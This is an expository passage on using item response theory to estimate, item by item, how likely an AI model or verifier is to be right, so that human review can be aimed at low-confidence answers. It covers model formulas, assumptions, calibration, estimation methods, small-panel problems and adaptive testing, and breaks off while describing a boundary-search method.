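# Estimating, item by item, where an AI model or its verifier can be trusted: item response theory and the routing of oversight

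## What item response theory says about a single question

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Its unit of analysis is the item, which is one question, task or input with a right and a wrong outcome. Educational testers developed IRT in the mid-twentieth century, and much of today's computerised adaptive testing uses it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the test.

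Nobody can check every answer from an AI system that produces thousands a day. An overseer would like to know how likely the model is to be right on each input, so that people can check the answers where that chance is low. The same is true of a verifier, the model, person or program that judges whether an answer is correct, because it is also competent on some inputs and not on others. Benchmarks mostly report an average, which doesn't show how reliable a model or verifier is on a single item.

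Two models can have the same average score but fail on different items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied how 1,348 language models answered 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A fine-tuned version of the small model Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 items correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 3,239. Both scored about 56%, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. These counts imply that both were right on 2,167 items, only Phi on 1,086, only the Llama model on 1,072, and neither on 1,436.

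If an overseer has time to review a tenth of DeepSeek's answers and knows only its average error rate, 44%, they have no reason to check one answer over another. Reviewing 576 answers at random would catch about 250 of the 2,522 errors. An overseer who knew which items DeepSeek fails could review 576 errors instead.

Even a model and its compressed version can have the same accuracy while answering different items correctly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares models that were shrunk to run on cheaper hardware with their originals. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 some individual results had changed. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model on one subject of the MMLU knowledge benchmark, 17.17% of the items went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed. That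 test had only 198 items, which makes an exact tie more likely by chance.

### From ability and difficulty to a probability

The fullest of the common response models is the three-parameter logistic model:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given model answers a given item correctly. The other symbols are:

- θ (theta), ability: the model's estimated position on a scale from weak to strong.
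- b, difficulty: the item's position on that same scale. Guessing aside, a model with θ = b has even odds of success.
- a, discrimination: how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes b.
- c, guessing: the chance of success for a test-taker of very low ability, about 0.25 on a four-option question if such test-takers pick at random.

The formula uses only the difference between θ and b, so the scale's zero point is a convention, as is its unit. Analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, which puts most test-takers between −3 and 3.

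Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model, which suits tasks where guessing doesn't help. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, drop the guessing term for video games because a player that presses buttons at random scores poorly. Giving every item the same discrimination as well leaves the one-parameter model, which is called the Rasch model when that shared value is 1. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), are then exp(θ − b), so an AI model whose ability is one unit higher than another's has about 2.7 times its odds on every item. Multidimensional IRT gives each AI model several abilities and each item a weight for each ability: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + … + a_Kθ_K − b))).

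The formulas arrived in a different order. Frederic Lord set out a two-parameter model in 1952, as Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, recount, using the cumulative normal curve where later writers use the logistic one. It was close kin to a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed in 1927 for how people compare two stimuli. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. Allan Birnbaum's 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* then gave the logistic two- and three-parameter forms, with Rasch's model as a special case. Birnbaum preferred the logistic curve for mathematical convenience. After rescaling by a constant of 1.7 it stays within 0.01 of the normal curve everywhere. (Some authors keep that constant in the formula and some do not, so discriminations from different papers need a check before anyone compares them.)

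Birnbaum also had evidence that each item needs its own discrimination parameter. In data from 3,805 examinees on five tests, the correlation between success on an item and the total score had a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 across items. Sampling error alone would have produced a standard deviation of less than 0.02.

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied the theory to AI language tasks in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They fitted a response model to answers from a large number of people, then placed language systems on the resulting human scale. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied IRT to machine-learning classifiers, with single data points as the items. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) list other uses from those years in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, including chatbots, machine translation and computer vision.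 More recent work mostly estimates the items' properties from a panel, the recorded answers of a set of AI models, rather than from people's answers.

### Four assumptions

The formula is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and for oversight each has a concrete meaning.

One assumption, called unidimensionality, is that a single ability accounts for a model's results on all the items. In the two-parameter model with positive discriminations, as Luo and colleagues point out, a model with higher θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. Models with equal θ have equal predicted chances on every item. Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability. Phi and DeepSeek have nearly equal scores, so their θ values would be almost identical, as would their predicted probabilities on each of the 5,761 items, and their 2,158 disagreements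 would be due to chance. An overseer could still use the Rasch model to send hard items to review before easy ones, but would review the same items for both AI models. Real AI models often violate the assumption of a single ability.

Local independence is the assumption that, once θ is known, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. The probability of a whole set of results is then the product of the separate probabilities. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Models* notes that items sharing a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this assumption. Consider batches of ten inputs, each with P = 0.9. If the assumption holds, about a third of the batches will be free of error and most of the rest will contain one or two mistakes. If one misleading document can spoil a whole batch, nine batches in ten may be free of error and the tenth entirely wrong. Average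 accuracy is the same in both cases, but an overseer who checks one answer per batch would miss most of the mistakes in the first case and detect the spoiled batches in the second.

The next assumption is monotonicity, which means that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. Sijtsma and Junker report that in data from human tests the curves generally rise, but local dips are common. They suggest that a dip could arise when middling test-takers use a complicated, half-correct method that gives wrong answers more often than the crude method weaker test-takers use. An item whose curve falls overall has negative discrimination, so strong models do worse on it than weak ones.

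The last assumption, invariance, matters most for oversight. It holds that an item's properties are the same for test-takers outside the group used to estimate them. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* adds that this applies to the true parameters, and that estimates from two samples will still differ somewhat. An overseer usually wants a prediction about a model that was not in the panel, perhaps one newer and stronger than any in it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that their indicators depend on the set of systems and the set of problems, and may change when either does. A comparison between people and machines gives an idea of the risk. Laverghetta and colleagues computed item statistics from 240 language models and compared them with statistics from human answers to the same kinds of question. The two agreed consistently well in some categories of linguistic skill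 and consistently poorly in others.

### The competence region

An overseer has to turn a probability into a decision, most simply by setting a threshold, τ (tau). A model's competence region is the set of items on which its probability of success is at least τ.

With no guessing, the condition P ≥ τ rearranges easily. Taking the logarithm of the odds on both sides gives a(θ − b) ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ)), and therefore

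θ ≥ b + ln(τ / (1 − τ)) / a.

For τ = 0.9 the logarithm is about 2.20. The model needs a margin of ability above the item's difficulty, and the size of the margin depends on the item's discrimination. Take a model with θ = 1 and an item of difficulty 0:

| Discrimination a | P for θ = 1, b = 0 | Ability needed for 90% when b = 0 | Greatest difficulty at which θ = 1 reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
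| 2 | 0.88 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.20 | −1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 4.39 | −3.39 |

The model's ability exceeds the item's difficulty by the same amount in every row. It nearly reaches the 90% threshold on the sharply discriminating item but falls far short on the weakly discriminating one, where reaching the threshold would take an ability of 4.39, beyond the normal range for test-takers. Some items of only average difficulty have no reliable solvers in the panel.

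The competence region therefore depends on an item's discrimination (a) as well as its difficulty (b). An item with b = −0.2 and a = 2 lies inside our model's region, at P = 0.92, while an item with b = −2 and a = 0.5 lies outside it, at P = 0.82, even though it is much easier as measured by b. Anyone who routes by difficulty alone will wrongly accept the second item.

The edge of the region is a band whose width depends on the discrimination, a. For a = 2, the chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% over 2.2 units of ability; for a = 0.5, it takes 8.8 units. The curve becomes a step, with failure certain below b and success certain above it, only in the limit of infinite discrimination. The sociologist Louis Guttman built a theory of attitude scales on such steps in the 1940s, but real data seldom fit them.

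Guessing lowers the ability a model needs to reach a target probability τ of answering correctly. With a guessing parameter c, the ability needed is b + ln((τ − c) / (1 − τ)) / a, provided τ is greater than c. On a four-option question with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the ability needed for 90% drops from 1.10 to 0.94. This enlarges the region where the model meets the target, but lucky guesses are a poor reason to trust its reasoning.

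The boundary items, on which the model succeeds about half the time, lie near the middle of the band. Although these are the worst items on which to accept an answer unchecked, they are the best for measuring the model, because the statistical information that a single answer carries about θ, which is a²P(1 − P) in the two-parameter model, is greatest when P is one half. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) builds a testing method on this, re-estimating the model's ability after each answer and then choosing the item with the highest information at that estimate. An overseer who sends boundary items to a person therefore also collects the results that are most useful for locating the boundary.

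### Good ranking and honest numbers

A predictor of success can be judged separately on ranking and calibration. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every success scores above every failure. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the answers with a predicted probability of 80% are right.

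A predictor can rank answers well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and a predictor assigns 50 of them a 95% chance of being right and the other 50 an 85% chance, but only 45 of the first group and 25 of the second are right. The AUC is 0.74, which is respectable, because the predictor has correctly identified the safer half. But an overseer who accepts everything above 80% will accept all 100 answers, expecting 10 errors and getting 30. If the two predictions were 90% and 50% instead, the ranking and the AUC would be the same, but the overseer would accept only the safer half and send the rest to review.

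Calibration alone is no use either. A predictor that gives each of the 100 answers a 70% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, which means it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. An overseer who knows only the benchmark average has the same information as this predictor.

How much calibration matters depends on the decision. If the budget is fixed at, say, 50 reviews, a ranking is enough, because the overseer simply reviews the 50 items with the lowest scores. If the overseer has to promise an error rate, or weigh the effort of a review against the harm of a mistake, the probabilities themselves have to be accurate. The same is true of the competence region. Because τ is a threshold on these probabilities, bad calibration puts the region in the wrong place.

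Some measures reflect both qualities. One is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In the example, the overconfident predictor scores 0.23, the constant 70% scores 0.21, and the corrected predictor scores 0.17. The overconfident predictor therefore does worse than one that gives every answer the same probability. Luo and colleagues use the Brier score and the related log loss to judge predictions for responses they withheld from the fitting.

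### Repeated attempts and similar items

A predicted success probability of 0.8 can mean that the model would succeed on 80% of repeated attempts at this item, or that it would always succeed on 80% of the items with the same a, b and c and always fail on the other 20%.

The founders of the theory described the probability in different ways. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch attached a probability to each encounter between one person and one item. Birnbaum's chapter defines P for a randomly selected examinee of given ability, so chance can enter through the choice of examinee. Holland (1990) discusses the history of these two interpretations, called the "stochastic subject" and random-sampling interpretations. An overseer has one model and a stream of inputs, so the natural version of random sampling samples items with similar parameters.

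The question was hard to settle with human test-takers because people remember an item they have just answered. Many AI models do not have that problem. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes that a model can be given the same item repeatedly if it has no memory between queries and samples its words with some randomness. The share of successes then directly estimates P for that item. With a hundred attempts, the standard error is 0.05 when P is near one half.

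Most response models are fitted to tables that hold only one result for each model on each item. A reader cannot tell from such a table whether a model gives varying answers to each item in a class or is consistently right on some items and consistently wrong on others. In the records of Luo and colleagues, a model named BgGPT attempted a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles called Web of Lies. It was right on all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Its success rate over the set was 49%, but it would be odd to conclude that it had a 49% chance of getting each puzzle right.

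An overseer should respond differently in the two cases. If the model succeeds on 80% of attempts at a yes-or-no item, independently each time, then a majority vote over five attempts is right 94% of the time, so the overseer can get more reliable answers by using more computing power. If the model is always right on 80% of such items and always wrong on the rest, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single attempt, and only another model or a person can help.

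Whether a model answers a question correctly also depends on the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model succeeds across rewordings that keep the meaning. They then report the share of questions whose accessibility is at least τ, which measures the size of a competence region directly, without a response model. In a controlled comparison, four models (GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B) answered questions from three benchmarks, in seven wordings each and five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they differed 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% within the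 same wording. Sampling one prompt repeatedly therefore overstates how reliable a model will be for users who phrase things their own way, so an overseer who estimates P by repetition should also vary the wording.

### Ability and accuracy as rival meanings of capability

Another objection, to the whole approach, is that ability as IRT defines it may not be what people mean when they ask how capable a model is. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score rests on some theory of capability, usually an unstated one. An ordinary average belongs to classical test theory, which treats the observed score as a true score plus random error and counts every item equally. IRT defines ability as a parameter of a particular formula, so two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

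Birnbaum's chapter gives a deliberately extreme example of how accuracy and estimated ability can differ. In the two-parameter model, all the information a set of answers gives about ability is in one weighted sum, the total discrimination of the items answered correctly. Suppose a test has two items with discrimination 100 and two with discrimination 1. A test-taker who gets only one of the high-discrimination items right scores 100. Another who gets only the two low-discrimination items right scores 2, and so has a lower estimated ability despite having twice the accuracy.

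The two approaches differ less in practice. Jo and Wilson compared them on seven small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the rankings were generally consistent. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with the easier questions. Lalor and colleagues had already reported in 2016 that high accuracy does not always imply a high IRT score.

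Defenders of IRT can reply that the average is no more neutral. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter shows that, if success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, the number of right answers is a complete summary of ability only when the Rasch model holds. Reporting accuracy as a measure of ability therefore assumes the Rasch model without testing it. This is a fair objection to reading a benchmark score as a measure of some underlying trait. It has less force against someone who only wants to know how often the AI model will be right on inputs drawn in the same way as the benchmark, because the average is a valid estimate of that without any response model.

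Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models and tested how well a score on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another that targets the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, their adaptive ability estimates missed the true rank by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for a competing method using the same number of items. They attribute the gain in this kind of validity to the IRT scoring rather than to the choice of items. However, they computed the rank on the second benchmark from accuracy, so the ability estimates were predicting accuracy. This suggests that ability and accuracy are less at odds than the dispute implies.

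Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average success across rewordings. In about half of the pairs, which model was better depended on whether a model had to succeed on all five wordings of a question or just one. On MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B beat LLaMA-3.1 8B by 10.0 points when all five had to succeed, and lost by 9.3 points when one was enough. An overseer who plans to accept answers unread should therefore prefer LLaMA-3, though a user who can recognise a good answer and try again may sensibly prefer LLaMA-3.1.

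The dispute over what "capability" means matters less for routing oversight than for leaderboards, because the overseer acts on P for the item at hand and uses θ only to calculate it. If the probabilities are calibrated, their average over the expected inputs is the expected accuracy, so the overseer doesn't have to choose between θ and accuracy. Relying on θ alone is risky because an item with a discrimination of 0.5 hardly affects the estimate of a model's ability, but a wrong answer to it can do as much harm as a wrong answer to any other item.

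## Estimating ability and difficulty from a table of answers

To calculate P for an item, an overseer needs θ, a and b, which nobody can observe directly. The overseer estimates them from a table with a row for each AI model in the panel and a column for each item, with a 1 where the model was right and a 0 where it was wrong. A fitting program searches for the abilities and item properties that make the whole table most probable.

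The steps are simplest in the Rasch model, where every item has the same discrimination. If the abilities are known, local independence makes the probability of an item's column the product of P for every model that was right and 1 − P for every model that was wrong. That product is largest at the difficulty where the predicted number of successes, which is the sum of P over the panel, equals the actual number. If 100 models all have θ = 0 and 73 of them solve an item, P has to be 0.73, so b is about −1. Similarly, if the difficulties are known, a model's ability is the value at which its predicted number of right answers equals the number it got. In practice both are unknown, so the program starts from a rough guess, such as each model's accuracy, and alternates between the two steps until the values stop changing. For the two-parameter model, the item step estimates each item's discrimination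 as well as its difficulty.

This scheme, joint maximum likelihood, doesn't converge to the true values when only one side of the table grows, because each new row or column adds another unknown to estimate. Under the Rasch model with two test-takers, the estimated difference in their abilities converges to twice the true difference as the number of items grows. With N test-takers, differences are overestimated by a factor of roughly N / (N − 1), so a panel of nine gives estimates about 12.5% too large.

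### Four ways to fit the model

In human testing, the number of people grows while the test stays the same length, so psychometricians stopped estimating abilities and item properties together. Marginal maximum likelihood instead assumes that abilities come from some distribution, usually a normal one. Starting with provisional item properties, the program uses each model's answers to calculate how probable each point on a grid of θ values is for that model. It then refits every item as if each model were spread over the grid in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the item properties stop changing. Finally, it estimates each model's ability with the item properties held fixed.

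That remedy suits tables with many test-takers. Benchmark tables tend to have many items, each with unknown properties, which is a reason to assume a distribution for those properties too. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treats both runs and tasks as draws from normal distributions when analyzing 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks.

Bayesian sampling gives every unknown a prior distribution. A Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) program then moves through combinations of values, visiting each in proportion to its probability given the table. This produces many plausible sets of values, called draws, and an overseer can compute P for each draw to see how widely it varies. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their 102-model panel this way. Samplers can fail to converge, so analysts need to check them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over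 Difficulty* (2026), which fits a one-parameter model, checks for disagreement between separate chains, too few effectively independent draws, and numerical breakdowns called divergent transitions. The main drawback of sampling is the time it takes. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) describes the most accurate Bayesian algorithms as prohibitively slow.

Variational inference replaces the sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, such as a normal curve for each unknown, and the program adjusts the centres and widths until the result is as close as possible to the true distribution. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that this was as accurate as MCMC and orders of magnitude faster. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses it to fit 14,042 items to the answers of 1,000 models. Accuracy seems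 to depend on the implementation, though. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), Qu, Heng and colleagues found the popular variational package py-irt so much less accurate than its competitors in simulations that they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks.

Neural estimators are the newest of the four. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PSN-IRT, in which one network pathway estimates each AI model's ability and another estimates each item's properties. Training adjusts both pathways to predict the cells of the table. PSN-IRT gives a single best value for each parameter, with no measure of uncertainty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds one to the trained network, without retraining, by placing a distribution over the weights of the last layer.

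Classical software can fail on large tables. Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a standard package that uses marginal maximum likelihood, on six benchmarks with answers from 2,211 models each. It failed to converge on the four longest, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. They attribute this to ill-conditioned data, such as items that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. Their method treats the table of log-odds as a product of two thin matrices, one for the AI models and one for the items, and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative.

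### Fixing the scale

Whatever the estimation method, the analyst has to supply a rule that fixes the scale's zero point and unit, because the data can't determine them. Replacing θ by (θ − m)/s, b by (b − m)/s and a by s·a gives exactly the same P in every cell. Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination also leaves P unchanged, which is why most programs require positive discriminations.

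Abilities are usually scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the panel, so both abilities and difficulties are relative to that panel. Suppose an item has b = 0.5 in one panel. In a second panel that is one unit stronger on average but equally spread out, the same item has b = −0.5. A model with θ = 0.5 on the first scale has a 0.5 probability of answering the item correctly, but an overseer who combined that θ with the second panel's b would compute P = 0.73.

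Analysts join two calibrations by using anchor items that appear in both and holding those items' difficulties fixed while they estimate everything else. They can also add a new model without refitting the whole table, because the model's answers to the anchor items are enough to place it on the old scale.

### Few models, many items

Human tests typically have thousands of test-takers and a modest number of questions, whereas AI benchmarks have many questions and relatively few models to answer them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyze 192 models and 5,067 usable items, which they describe as the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations so far.

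The table's shape affects which estimates are precise. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, confirmed by simulation that the error in the item properties falls with the square root of the number of models, while the error in the abilities falls with the square root of the number of items. A long benchmark with a small panel therefore gives precise abilities, as a leaderboard requires, but it gives imprecise difficulties, and an overseer needs those to make a decision about one item. In Bulut's data, the abilities have a median standard error of 0.14 and a reliability of 0.99. Some benchmarks for AI agents are also short. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists one with 89 system-administration tasks and another with 40 security challenges. With 40 items, the standard error of a Rasch ability is at least 0.32.

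A short derivation shows how imprecise the difficulties are. Take the Rasch model and suppose that the abilities are known exactly. The logarithm of the probability of one item's column changes with b at a rate equal to the predicted number of successes minus the actual number. Differentiating again gives minus the sum of P(1 − P) over the panel. This curvature is the statistical information about b. When it is large, the probability drops steeply on either side of the best value, and the standard error is approximately

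SE(b) = 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P)).

P(1 − P) is at most 0.25, when P is one half. The smallest possible standard error for N models is therefore 2/√N, which requires every model in the panel to have an even chance of answering the item correctly. The last column of the table uses a more realistic case, with a hard item (b = 2) and abilities that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

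| Models in panel | Smallest possible SE of b | 95% range of P for an item estimated to lie on a model's boundary | SE for an item with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 1,348 | 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.08 |

So with 17 models, if an item's estimated difficulty equals a model's ability, the model's true probability of answering it correctly could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72, even in the best case. For the hard item, the range is 0.20 to 0.80. With the 1,348 models that Luo and colleagues studied, this source of error is small.

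Discrimination is even harder to estimate. By the same kind of calculation, an item with a = 1 and average difficulty has a standard error of 0.26 for a in a panel of 100, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.5 and 1.5. The margin of ability that a model needs for a 90% chance of success is 2.20/a, which ranges from about 1.4 to 4.5 across those estimates. A hundred models are too few to locate the edge of the competence region for an individual item, though they may be enough for averages over many items.

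All these figures also assume that the models are independent test-takers, and many are near-copies of one another. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Difficulties fitted to two random halves of that panel correlate at 0.992, which sounds close to perfect. But the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24, so even that correlation leaves a typical error of about 0.2 in each half, against a theoretical minimum of 0.09 for 500 models. The two halves also contain many of the same families, so their agreement says little about a model from a new one. (*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* treats the redundancy as harmless for item properties, which seems optimistic if the aim is to predict for new families.)

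### Simulations, recovery checks and priors

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the four methods cope with tables of this shape. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial tables under three common response models, and tried to recover the values they had put in. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The newer, scalable ones kept running but could give unreliable item properties and rankings when the panel was small or its abilities were not normally distributed. Abilities in AI panels are often not normally distributed, because they cluster by model family and generation.

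Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues' warning that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item properties well. An older rule of thumb is that a stable two-parameter fit needs at least 200. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports fits with only 15 models as test-takers. The one-parameter fit converged, but the two-parameter fit did not, even after two million function evaluations and with a penalty on extreme discriminations. The penalty kept the discriminations below 1.7, but the difficulties ran from −31.9 to 25.2, on a scale where most values should lie within a few units of zero.

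According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues recommend checking the estimates by simulating data from the fitted model. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the procedure. The analyst uses the fitted parameters to compute P for every cell, draws a new table of ones and zeros from those probabilities, refits the model to that table, puts both sets of estimates on the same scale, and compares them. If the second fit can't reproduce the first, the table is too small to support the estimates. Bulut ran a related check on simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds (a scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and prompts), and the estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Because the simulated data follow the response model by construction, passing such a check shows that the panel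 is large enough if the response model is right, but provides no evidence that it is right.

Small panels of models distort the estimates most for the items that look best. If every model above some ability solves an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination, a, grows without limit. With 20 models, this will happen by chance to many ordinary items, so choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination partly selects for luck.

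To measure the effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their panel at random into two halves and fitted a two-parameter model to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked up the same items in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination, averaged over ten splits. On HarmBench, a similar benchmark, they kept 38%. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the ordinary range raised the figures to 68% and 76% and left most of the estimates unchanged.

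Overestimating an item's discrimination can make an overseer too confident when a model's ability is close to the item's difficulty. If an item has a fitted discrimination (a) of 4 and the model's ability is half a unit above its difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 88%. If the true discrimination is 28% of the fitted value, the real chance is 64%. Priors are therefore nearly essential for panels of one or two hundred models. Even with priors, the top items lost about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination.

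### Repeated samples and answer probabilities

Since new models are scarce, one option is to collect more data from each by having it attempt every item repeatedly. The count of successes can then replace the single 1 or 0. This barely changes the fitting. The probability of a cell becomes the binomial probability of, say, 31 successes in 40 attempts.

Repetition removes some of the noise in each cell. It doesn't add test-takers, as Takayama and Shimizu stress, and an item's difficulty depends on how a variety of models fare on it. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) roughly compares the effects of using fewer responses and fewer models, starting from a panel of six models with 20 responses per item. Cutting the responses to 15 preserved between 89.8% and 98.3% of the decisions about individual items, depending on the benchmark. Cutting the panel to three models, while keeping the two at the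 ends of the scale, preserved between 65.6% and 94.8%. Both ends of the range are lower with fewer models, as one would expect, but the comparison is not quite fair because the cut in models is proportionally larger.

The probability that a model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question also gives more detail than a right-or-wrong score, since a model that assigns it 0.95 and one that assigns it 0.40 may both score 1. Takayama and Shimizu use such fractions in the two-parameter model alongside right-or-wrong scores. For a fraction q, their criterion weights log P by q and log(1 − P) by 1 − q, which reduces to the usual formula when q is 0 or 1. This works as long as the fraction and the score have the same average for given θ, a and b.

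In their simulations, answer probabilities were considerably more informative than right-or-wrong scores. When they started with right-or-wrong scores from 100 models, adding answer probabilities from 50 more models gave slightly smaller errors in the item properties than adding right-or-wrong scores from 100 more. Adding right-or-wrong scores from a few models to a panel with answer probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier data equal weight. But the size of the advantage comes from an assumption, since they generated the probabilities with less variance than the scores.

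Real data did not fully meet the requirement of equal averages. For 22 models, Takayama and Shimizu had both answer probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong scores from HELM, Stanford's evaluation project. The right-or-wrong scores tended to give higher ability estimates, largely for an arithmetical reason. A model that assigns 0.4 to the right option and 0.2 to each of three wrong ones always picks the right answer, so its accuracy is 100% while its average probability is 40%. Most of the gap disappeared when they counted only whether the most probable option was correct. An overseer who accepts or rejects the model's chosen answer needs P to be the probability that this answer is right. Answer probabilities can therefore make item calibration more precise, but they need to be checked against right-or-wrong scores before they are used to set a threshold. They are also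 unavailable for many of the models that matter most, since some providers do not disclose them and reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

### Choosing the next item

Once the items' properties have been estimated, a small selection of items is enough to place a new model on the scale. The standard error of the model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, which is the sum of a²P(1 − P) over its answers. An item with a = 2 on the model's boundary, where P = 0.5, contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1. An item with a = 0.5 contributes at most 0.0625, so at least 16 such items are needed to provide the same information. Twenty-five items with a = 2 on the boundary give a standard error of 0.2.

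Adaptive testing uses this by always choosing the item that is most informative at the current estimate of θ. Items therefore get harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones, and the test can stop once the standard error is small enough. When Hofmann and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during its training, they needed about 20 items to separate it from its neighbours on a leaderboard early on, and more than 80 midway through.

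Their wider experiment covered six language models, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each, on six benchmarks. It separates the effect of scoring from that of item choice. They measured how much a model's score fluctuated between successive checkpoints relative to its overall progress, where lower is better. With ten randomly chosen items, this variation was 29.0 for plain accuracy and 18.2 for scoring by ability. Choosing the items adaptively as well reduced it to 10.7. With 500 items the three figures were 10.2, 10.9 and 4.9, so all of the improvement at that size came from the choice of items.

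The advantage of adaptive testing depends on what the tester wants to know. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used adaptive tests to predict a model's score on the full benchmark. Ten adaptive items beat ten random ones by 18% to 34% on three safety benchmarks, but with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. This is expected because a random sample represents the whole benchmark, while an adaptive one is concentrated around a single difficulty. Adaptive tests also favour items with high estimated discrimination. High estimates are the most likely to be inflated, so the tests' stated standard errors will tend to be too small.

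Measuring θ more precisely does not make the outcome on a boundary item predictable. If a tester knows that θ equals b, then P is one half, and no forecast of that answer from θ and b alone can beat a coin toss. With a standard error of 0.14, the median in Bulut's data, P for a boundary item lies between 0.43 and 0.57. Further testing would narrow that range, but the overseer would be no better able to tell whether a given answer is right. Better measurement does show more accurately which items lie on the boundary, and it can predict totals, such as about 50 successes in 100 independent boundary items, give or take 5. To learn which answers are right, the overseer needs information about the particular item or answer that θ does not contain.

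### Searching for a model's boundary

Adaptive testing can only choose among existing items, and a benchmark may have few near a given model's boundary. Wang, Yu and Zhang therefore build new items in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026). Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user.

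They first set up a scale with a panel of nine open-weight models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each model attempted each item 40 times. They kept an item only if at least one panel model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left between 183 and 416 anchor items per category. They then fitted a Rasch model to the counts by joint maximum likelihood. This method tends to stretch the scale, but much less when there are 40 attempts for every pair of model and item.

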